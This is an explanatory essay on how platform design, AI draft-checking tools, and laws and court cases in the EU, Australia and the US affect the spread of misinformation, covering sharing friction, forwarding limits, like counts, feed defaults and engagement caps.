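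Suppose a feed contains a rumour with an engagement score of 0.8 and a quality of 0.2, and a careful report with an engagement score of 0.2 and a quality of 0.6. If users choose what to share in proportion to engagement, 80 of every 100 attempts will be for the rumour. A pop-up that stops a tenth of the attempts for each post lets through 72 shares of the rumour and 18 of the report. There are fewer posts, but the rumour still makes up four fifths of them. If users learn to choose in proportion to quality instead, they pick the rumour only a quarter of the time.

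In the full simulation, friction alone again reduced the number of posts without improving their average quality. When friction stopped 10 percent of attempts to share and everyone who met it learned from it, average quality rose by more than a third, to 0.47. If users applied the lesson only half the time, average quality reached 0.41. Stopping more than 10 percent of attempts didn't raise quality further, because friction also blocked posts from people who had learned to choose well.

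Jahn and colleagues propose short quizzes to teach users a platform's rules, such as how it defines misinformation. A Norwegian public broadcaster has used a similar idea, asking readers questions about an article before they could comment on it. But Jahn and colleagues' simulation assumes that learning makes people choose by quality, so it can't show whether a quiz would have that effect. A later version appeared in the journal *npj Complexity* in 2025. According to the University of Copenhagen's *Small digital frictions can slow the spread of misinformation* (2025), the researchers' next step was a test on real users.

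### Forwarding limits and long chains

WhatsApp can't check messages for accuracy because its encryption lets only the sender and recipients read them, so it has limited forwarding instead. In 2018, after rumours on the app led to mob killings in India, it limited users there to forwarding a message to five chats at once. In January 2019 it lowered the limit elsewhere from 20 chats to five, and said the change had cut forwarding by 25 percent. In April 2020 it limited messages that had already passed through a chain of five or more forwards to one chat at a time. WhatsApp reported a 70 percent drop in the number of these messages.

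Lowering the forwarding limit sharply reduces how many chats a message can reach. If everyone forwards a message to the maximum number of chats, three rounds of forwarding reach up to 8,000 chats with a limit of 20 and 125 with a limit of five. A limit of five is still loose because a chat can be a group. When WhatsApp groups held up to 256 people, one user could reach about 1,280 people at once. In 2019, Philipe de Freitas Melo and colleagues modelled the spread of messages through public groups and found that the limits could delay a message considerably but would not stop a highly viral one.

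The company's figures count all forwards, both true and false. Some of the missing messages in April 2020 were probably useful, such as local offers of help during the pandemic. Limits improve accuracy only if false messages rely on long chains more than true ones do. Jahn and colleagues cite a model in which this happens because people change messages as they pass them on. If each forward has a 10 percent chance of introducing an error, 81 percent of messages are still accurate after two forwards but only 35 percent after ten. A cap on the length of chains would then remove mostly messages that contain errors. The argument is weaker for images and videos, which stay the same however often people forward them, and it doesn't apply to messages that were false from the start.

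Anderson and colleagues cite internal Facebook figures showing that much of the misinformation people view, especially false photos, travels through long chains of reshares. According to documents reported by the Wall Street Journal in 2021, Facebook's ranking had given extra weight to posts that people were likely to pass down such a chain. Tests showed that removing this weight for political and health posts reduced the spread of false material, and Facebook removed it for those posts in spring 2020. An employee who proposed extending the change to other subjects wrote that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, was open to testing it but wouldn't launch it if it materially reduced "meaningful social interactions". Frances Haugen, the former employee who disclosed the documents, has recommended disabling the share button on posts that have already been reshared twice, so that people would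 have to copy and paste them to pass them on.

Limiting the length of reshare chains would probably harm news less than removing reshares altogether. In the 2020 Facebook experiment, removing reshares cut the amount of political news people saw and left them knowing less about the news. Nobody outside the company has compared the two approaches on real users.

### Hiding the like count

Like counts influence what readers choose as well as what authors write. In the Music Lab experiment, visible download counts made songs' early leads grow. A 2020 study by Mihai Avram, Nicholas Micallef, Sameer Patil and Filippo Menczer found a similar effect with news. It analysed data from more than 8,500 players of an online game that imitates a news feed and shows a random engagement count on each article. The higher the count, the more likely players were to like or share an article from a questionable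 source, and the less likely they were to check it.

By contrast, a 2022 experiment by Ziv Epstein, Hause Lin, Pennycook and Rand found that showing engagement counts increased the sharing of true news relative to false. The 628 American participants saw a simulated feed with or without counts. High counts also made people more likely to like and share a post. The game tested how people react to a high number on a dubious article, whereas this experiment compared having numbers with having none. A platform that hides all counts removes both misleading and useful signals, so accuracy could improve or worsen.

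Instagram ran the largest trials of hidden like counts, starting in Canada in 2019 and then in several other countries, to reduce the pressure people felt. Users couldn't see the like counts on other people's posts but could still see their own. Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, said in 2021 that the change had affected how people felt and how much they used the app less than the company expected. Instagram then let users choose whether to hide the counts. The trials weren't about accuracy, and authors were still rewarded with likes and could still learn from them which posts succeeded.

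### Longer posts and slower conversations

A short post may leave out a qualification because it doesn't fit. This correction of the Los Angeles rumour has 147 characters: "The AP loaded one group of candidates at 8:35 and Pratt's group a minute later. He gained 21,870 votes in that update, more than either main rival." It would have been too long for Twitter before November 2017, when the company raised the limit for most languages from 140 characters to 280.

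Twitter reported that 9 percent of English tweets had hit the old 140-character limit, while only 1 percent hit the new, longer limit during its trial. Just 5 percent of the tweets in the trial were longer than 140 characters. Kokil Jaidka, Alvin Zhou and Yphtach Lelkes (2019) used the change as a natural experiment. They classified 358,242 replies to American politicians from January 2017 to March 2018 and looked for a sudden shift when the limit changed. Replies became less uncivil, more polite and more constructive, but empathy and respect were declining.

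Looking for a sudden break makes it less likely that a gradual trend is mistaken for an effect of the new limit, but another event in the same weeks could also cause a break. The study didn't measure accuracy, and a longer post can include a qualification or a second false claim. The result supports the modest conclusion that a very tight limit makes political argument worse, but it doesn't show that people use extra space to be more accurate.

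Slow mode limits how often each member of a group chat can post. Telegram and Discord offer it, and group administrators choose the waiting time. A one-hour wait limits each member to 24 messages a day, which reduces volume and stops a few people from filling the chat. Its effect on accuracy is less clear. Someone can post a rumour in one message, while the person correcting it may need several to answer questions and has to wait between them. Administrators could exempt people they trust to make corrections. Slow mode has mostly spread as a way to keep order, without trials that measured whether chats became more accurate.

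Batching delays notifications and delivers them together at set times. In a 2015 experiment, Kostadin Kushlev and Elizabeth Dunn asked 124 people to check email only three times a day for one week and as often as they liked for another. Participants reported less stress in the limited week. Nicholas Fitz and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned 237 smartphone users in India to different notification schedules for two weeks. Those who received notifications in three daily batches felt more attentive, productive and in control than those who received them as usual. Those who got no notifications felt more anxious.

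Workplace chat could use batching too, and products such as Slack already let users pause notifications and schedule messages. Batching might give people time to read a whole thread before replying to its first message, or let a correction arrive together with the mistake. However, both experiments measured people's wellbeing and attention, not the accuracy of what they wrote. Batching would also delay true warnings in an emergency.

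### AI tools that check a draft

Most AI fact-checking, including AI-written Community Notes, happens after a post is public. A tool that checked drafts could catch errors before they spread. *Design Sketches* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes several such tools. They are proposals, although early versions of some components exist.

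One rough proposal is a tool that would highlight misleading rhetoric as people read. It would break a text into claims, fetch the passages the text cites, use classifiers to find problems such as loaded language or selective quotation, and decide which ones to flag. In "write mode", it would show writers these flags before they publish. A simpler version would show a claim next to the passage it cites, so that the writer could see whether they match.

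Another proposed tool, provenance tracing, would follow each claim back through its citations to the original data, score the reliability of every link, and detect circular citations. For the Los Angeles screenshot, such a tool might have traced the number to the Associated Press feed and reported it as genuine without testing the accusation of fraud, as the AI tool that drafts Community Notes did at first.

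Forethought estimates that thoroughly checking a sentence might take five calls to an AI model, each using 1,000 tokens, the small chunks of text that AI companies charge for. Checking an hour's reading, about 600 sentences, would use 3 million tokens and cost at least $1, and perhaps tens or hundreds of dollars, at late-2025 prices. Checking a five-sentence draft would use 25,000 tokens. That would cost less than a cent if an hour's reading costs $1 to check, and 83 cents if it costs $100. One check by the author is therefore far cheaper than separate checks by thousands of readers, though a platform could also run one check and show everyone the result.

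Errors are a harder problem than cost. Forethought acknowledges that mistakes can accumulate when AI models build on one another's output. If a tool judges each link correctly 95 percent of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets every link of a five-step chain right only 77 percent of the time. If it approves a false claim, a writer who trusts it might publish that claim with more confidence than before.

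Researchers have tested simpler tools that comment on tone. In a randomized trial, Twitter asked people to reconsider replies that its software classified as offensive, and those people posted 6 percent fewer offensive tweets than the control group. In a 2023 experiment by Lisa Argyle and colleagues, 1,574 people with opposing views on gun control talked online in pairs. In some conversations, an AI model offered one participant more polite or understanding ways to phrase a message before sending it. The other participant then rated the conversation more highly and was more willing to respect opposing views, though neither person's opinion on guns changed much. These trials show that people will revise a message when software suggests it, but not that they will remove a false claim that is likely to get attention.

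The effect of writing tools depends on whether authors want the help. *Some tools for collective epistemics* (Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, Forethought, 2026) recognises that its proposed tools are most valuable when many people use them, but that most people won't seek them out. It suggests building them into existing platforms or starting with users who have a strong reason to avoid mistakes, such as journalists and researchers. It also invites others to build the tools, in the hope that easier checking will eventually make honesty worthwhile. Until then, authors who earn money from views have little reason to install a tool that recommends a duller headline.

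## What can laws and courts require of platforms?

A law can bind every large platform, including those that would lose money by complying. Governments and courts have tried to change which feed people see first, how apps keep them scrolling, what paid posters disclose, where advertising money goes and when a platform is liable for what it recommends. Most of these measures aim to protect children or prevent compulsive use, so any effect on accuracy is indirect.

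| Measure | Status in late 2026 | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | In force; findings against TikTok still preliminary | Choice of feed, duty to assess and reduce risks |
| EU Digital Fairness Act | Proposed on November 11, 2026 | Autoplay, endless scrolling, influencers' disclosures |
| Australian default-feed policy | Government plan | Ranked feeds become opt-in |
| California and New York feed laws | Passed in 2024 | Ranked feeds for minors need a parent's consent |
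| Meta's settlement with US states | Agreed on August 26, 2026 | Young people's use of Facebook and Instagram |
| Limit on engagement per post | Academic proposal | How far any single post can spread |

### A feed without profiling

The Digital Services Act (DSA) puts its strictest duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the European Union. They must offer a version of each feed that doesn't rely on profiling, which means analysing personal data to predict what someone will like or do. They don't have to make that version the default. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital-rights group, sued Meta because Facebook and Instagram kept returning people to the profiled feed. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to make the feed without profiling easy to choose and to remember each user's choice.

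A feed without profiling can still depend on engagement metrics. When TikTok introduced such a feed in 2023, it said users would see videos popular in their region and around the world. A false video that millions of people have watched could spread there too.

### Risk assessments and the cases against TikTok

The DSA also requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their systems create, including risks to elections, public health and users' wellbeing. This could cover ranking that spreads false claims about a vote. But each company writes its own assessment, and the law doesn't make false statements illegal.

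The European Commission, which enforces the DSA against the largest platforms, has mostly used these duties against TikTok over other harms. In February 2026 it made a preliminary finding that endless scrolling and other features could put users into "autopilot mode". *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that a fine could reach 6 percent of the global turnover of TikTok's owner, ByteDance. That would be about $11 billion, based on the $186 billion that ByteDance reportedly hoped to make in 2025. TikTok called the findings "categorically false" and promised to contest them.

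On November 6, 2026, the Commission made a second preliminary finding, this one about TikTok's ranking. The Commission says that the more people interact with videos about sadness, isolation or body image, the more of them TikTok recommends. In *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, Martin (2026) reports that officials called this the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommendations. Investigators found that TikTok had identified some of the problems in its own risk assessments but had not analysed them properly or added adequate safeguards. TikTok can respond before any final decision.

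A ruling against TikTok could establish that a platform is responsible for what its ranking system repeatedly shows one person, but it wouldn't necessarily help with a false claim that a million people each see once. Dittmer (2026) argues in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media* that individual cases are not enough and that Europe needs binding design rules.

The Commission's guidelines on protecting minors come closer to addressing the measurement problem. *Digital Regulation*, a summary by the law firm Osborne Clarke, says they ask platforms to prioritise what children explicitly say they want over signals from their behaviour. This is the stated-preference ranking that Milli and colleagues tried on Twitter. The guidelines also recommend default settings that turn off autoplay, push notifications and "streaks", which reward people for using an app every day.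 They advise platforms on how to comply with the DSA but don't create separate legal obligations.

The EU addresses the link between false claims and money most directly through a voluntary code on disinformation, which became part of the DSA framework in July 2025. Its signatories, including Google, Meta and TikTok, promise among other things to keep advertising revenue away from people who spread disinformation. X, which has the best-documented payouts for engagement, left the code in 2023, though the DSA itself still applies to it.

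### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

The Digital Fairness Act would replace the EU's main directive on unfair commercial practices. Neither the European Parliament nor the Council, which represents national governments, had taken a position on it when it appeared in November. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) notes that the act would apply 12 months after entering into force, which gives companies little time to redesign their interfaces. The Commission could fine companies up to 6 percent of worldwide turnover for large cross-border breaches.

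Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that the proposal counts continued use of a service as a "transactional decision". Consumer law usually concerns decisions to buy something, but people pay nothing to scroll through Instagram. This definition would make the law apply more clearly to the design of free, advertising-funded apps.

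Services would have to let adults switch off features designed, or reasonably foreseen, to encourage compulsive use, such as autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling and streaks, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Digital Fairness Act*. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), who works for the campaign group European Digital Rights, objects that the Commission considered turning these features off by default for everyone but rejected the idea, partly to avoid disrupting companies' business models and consumers' experience. Among people who told the Commission they supported EU action on addictive design, 58 percent wanted such features to be opt-in. She expects the off switches to become as tiresome as cookie banners. Like Bluesky's optional feeds, an off switch helps only the people who use it, so it will probably change much less than a new default would.

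Letting people turn off automatic loading might do little for accuracy, even if many did. Suppose someone who usually scrolls through 60 posts stops at 30 because the feed no longer loads more by itself. That person sees fewer false posts, but the 30 that remain are the ones the platform ranked highest. If provocative posts tend to rank near the top, they make up a larger share of the shorter feed.

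Influencers who are paid to promote products would have to label each promotion with the words "advertisement" or "commercial collaboration". The rule could apply to an influencer paid by a prediction market to advertise its election bets, as long as the post promotes the market. It probably wouldn't cover someone who spreads a rumour for a share of a platform's revenue, because that person isn't promoting anyone's product.

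A separate proposal, the KIDS Act, covers children. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026), in *From Buzzword to Legal Category*, say these two proposals are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions, which create legal obligations.

### Chronological defaults in Australia and US states

In September 2026 the Australian government was moving ahead with a plan to make ranked feeds opt-in. Hutchinson (2026), in *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?*, expects other countries to watch the results. Meta and other companies reply that although users say they prefer feeds without algorithms, they always engage less when they get them. Hutchinson asks whether less engagement would be bad, since people might benefit from scrolling less.

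The effect on accuracy would probably differ between platforms. In the experiments described earlier, the chronological feed showed people more posts from untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram, but more posts from news outlets on X. A chronological default would also strengthen the reward for volume, because it would not rank repeat authors lower, as X's algorithm does.

Australia could still provide evidence that the earlier experiments could not. Changing the default for a whole country would change what authors there gain from different kinds of posts, an effect that Clementson says short trials on individual readers miss. Researchers could compare what local politicians and news outlets post before and after the change, though authors with mostly foreign audiences would have little reason to adapt.

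Laws that California and New York passed in 2024 apply a similar rule to children. Platforms need a parent's consent before showing a minor an "addictive feed", broadly one that selects posts using data about that user. New York's law takes effect 180 days after the state's attorney general finalises the rules she proposed in September 2025. Both states justify their laws as protecting children's mental health. A chronological feed may help teenagers sleep better, but it can still show them frequent rumours from accounts they follow.

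### Meta's settlement and liability for recommendations

Courts can also change a platform's incentives by making harm expensive. State attorneys general accused Meta of designing addictive products for children, and the case went to trial in August 2026. Meta settled a day after Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, testified, and before Mark Zuckerberg was due to. The agreement includes 51 attorneys general, according to ABC News' *Meta settles with states in landmark social media addiction trial* (2026). Meta will also add child-safety measures to Facebook and Instagram, according to Scripps News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states* (2026), an Associated Press report. NBC News' *Meta agrees to settle social media addiction suit with states* gives a different amount, up to $16 billion.

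The $17 billion payment equals about 26 days of Meta's advertising revenue at its rate in the second quarter of 2026. That is enough to make a company think carefully about features for teenagers. But the case concerned addiction, and the payment doesn't reduce what Meta earns when an adult spends more time on a false post.

Suing platforms over false posts themselves is much harder, because Section 230 of a 1996 American law generally protects online services from liability for what their users publish. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a federal appeals court held that Section 230 did not cover TikTok's recommendation of a video, because the recommendation was TikTok's own speech. The video showed a "blackout challenge", in which people choke themselves until they pass out, and a ten-year-old girl had died after TikTok recommended it to her. In 2025 another appeals court disagreed in *M.P.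 v. Meta*, a case over whether Facebook's algorithm had radicalised the man who murdered nine people at a church in Charleston.

If more courts followed *Anderson*, platforms would have to consider the risk of being sued for recommending dangerous or defamatory posts. But anyone suing would still have to show that the post broke a law or caused an injury the law recognises. American law protects most false statements about public affairs, so probably nobody could sue over the rumour about the Los Angeles vote count.

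### The free-speech objection

The US First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict speech, and platforms argue that their feeds are speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court considered laws from Texas and Florida that limited how platforms could remove or demote posts. It sent both cases back because the lower courts had not examined everything the laws covered. But it said that platforms make "expressive choices" when they use their own standards to select and order posts, and that the First Amendment protects those choices. The government can't override these choices to produce what it considers a better balance of views.

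The Court did not decide how to treat an algorithm that responds only to how users behave and applies none of the platform's own standards. Engagement-based ranking comes close to this, since X's published formula mostly adds up predicted reactions. X could argue that its feed still reflects its judgment, because it chose the formula's weights and hides some hateful and violent posts.

A platform that ranks posts by credibility has a stronger claim to free-speech protection than one that ranks them only by predicted clicks, which makes it harder to promote accuracy by law. A law requiring platforms to favour accurate posts would also make officials decide what is accurate. Courts would almost certainly apply strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling reason and the least restrictive means, and few laws survive it.

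In the main ruling on feeds for minors, a federal appeals court declined in September 2025 to block most of California's law, partly because whether a personalised feed is expressive depends on how its algorithm works. The court blocked a rule that would have hidden like counts from minors by default, because the rule singled out one kind of content. Meta, Google and TikTok then brought their own challenges to the law.

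### Limiting the volume of speech

In *Reclaiming the Marketplace of Ideas from the Digital Cauldron of Illicit Loves* (2025), Wendy Tam, a political scientist and computer scientist at Vanderbilt University, proposes a way to regulate platforms without judging content. Her model is a 1989 Supreme Court case about noisy concerts in New York's Central Park. The city required performers to use its sound equipment and technician, and the Court allowed this because the city was controlling loudness, not the music. Such a rule must be neutral about content, serve an important public interest, be narrowly tailored to that interest, and leave people ample other ways to communicate.

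Tam compares a platform's amplification to a megaphone and would limit how much engagement any single post can receive, regardless of its content or accuracy. She doesn't say what the limit should be. Her evidence for using engagement as a proxy for harm comes from Zuckerberg, who wrote that the closer a post comes to breaking Facebook's rules, the more people engage with it, even when they say afterwards that they dislike it.

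In her main example, the activist James O'Keefe claimed in November 2020 that a Pennsylvania postmaster had ordered mail-in ballots backdated. More than 81,000 users interacted with his posts, producing over 122,000 tweets, and nearly all the discussion came from people retweeting him. He later retracted the claim. A limit would have forced the story to spread through other sources, some of which might have checked it.

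A limit would also narrow some of the gaps between rumours and corrections. With a limit of one million views per post, Musk's claim about voter turnout in Henrico County would have had about 10 times as many views as the county's reply, instead of about 260 times.

Tam anticipates the objection that popular posts are often harmless, such as Lionel Messi's after Argentina won the 2022 World Cup, which drew more than 75 million likes. She answers that celebrities have other ways to reach people and that news organisations will spread important stories. This is less convincing for an unknown witness whose only audience is online. A limit could also stop an accurate warning from spreading in the first hour of an emergency, before any newsroom has picked it up.

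The limit would do little about volume, and might reward it. Under a one-million limit, an author who wants 25 million views needs at least 25 posts, when one could have been enough before. Tam acknowledges that people would post near-copies and suggests detecting them with software like the system YouTube uses to find copyrighted material. That wouldn't catch someone who posts 25 different false claims. The limit also would not have affected the supersharers of 2020, who spread false links through many small posts.

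Tam's limit also raises legal doubts. Rules about the time, place and manner of speech usually apply to public property, and platforms are private companies, though Tam suggests that courts might come to treat them as a hybrid of public and private. Engagement also measures how an audience responds, and in *Forsyth County v. Nationalist Movement* (1992), the Supreme Court held that listeners' reactions are not a content-neutral basis for regulating speech. It struck down a rule that let a county charge marchers more if it expected a hostile crowd. Tam's limit would treat approval and anger alike, which might distinguish it from the county's rule, but nobody has tested that argument in court.

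### Taxing engagement

Tam argues that no platform will reduce engagement on its own, because its users would move to a competitor, and that changing financial incentives may work faster than other laws. She describes a proposal by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson to tax a company's digital advertising revenue above $500 million a year at 50 percent. She also describes the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig's proposal to tax advertising profits, with the tax rising exponentially once users' engagement passes a "healthy" level.

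A flat tax on advertising revenue would still let platforms gain from keeping people scrolling. If an extra hour brings in 10 cents, a 50 percent tax leaves 5 cents. A tax that rises steeply with time spent could take more than the 10 cents, giving the platform a reason to let people leave. But someone would have to decide how much time is healthy, and the tax would treat an hour of reading careful reporting the same as an hour of reading rumours.
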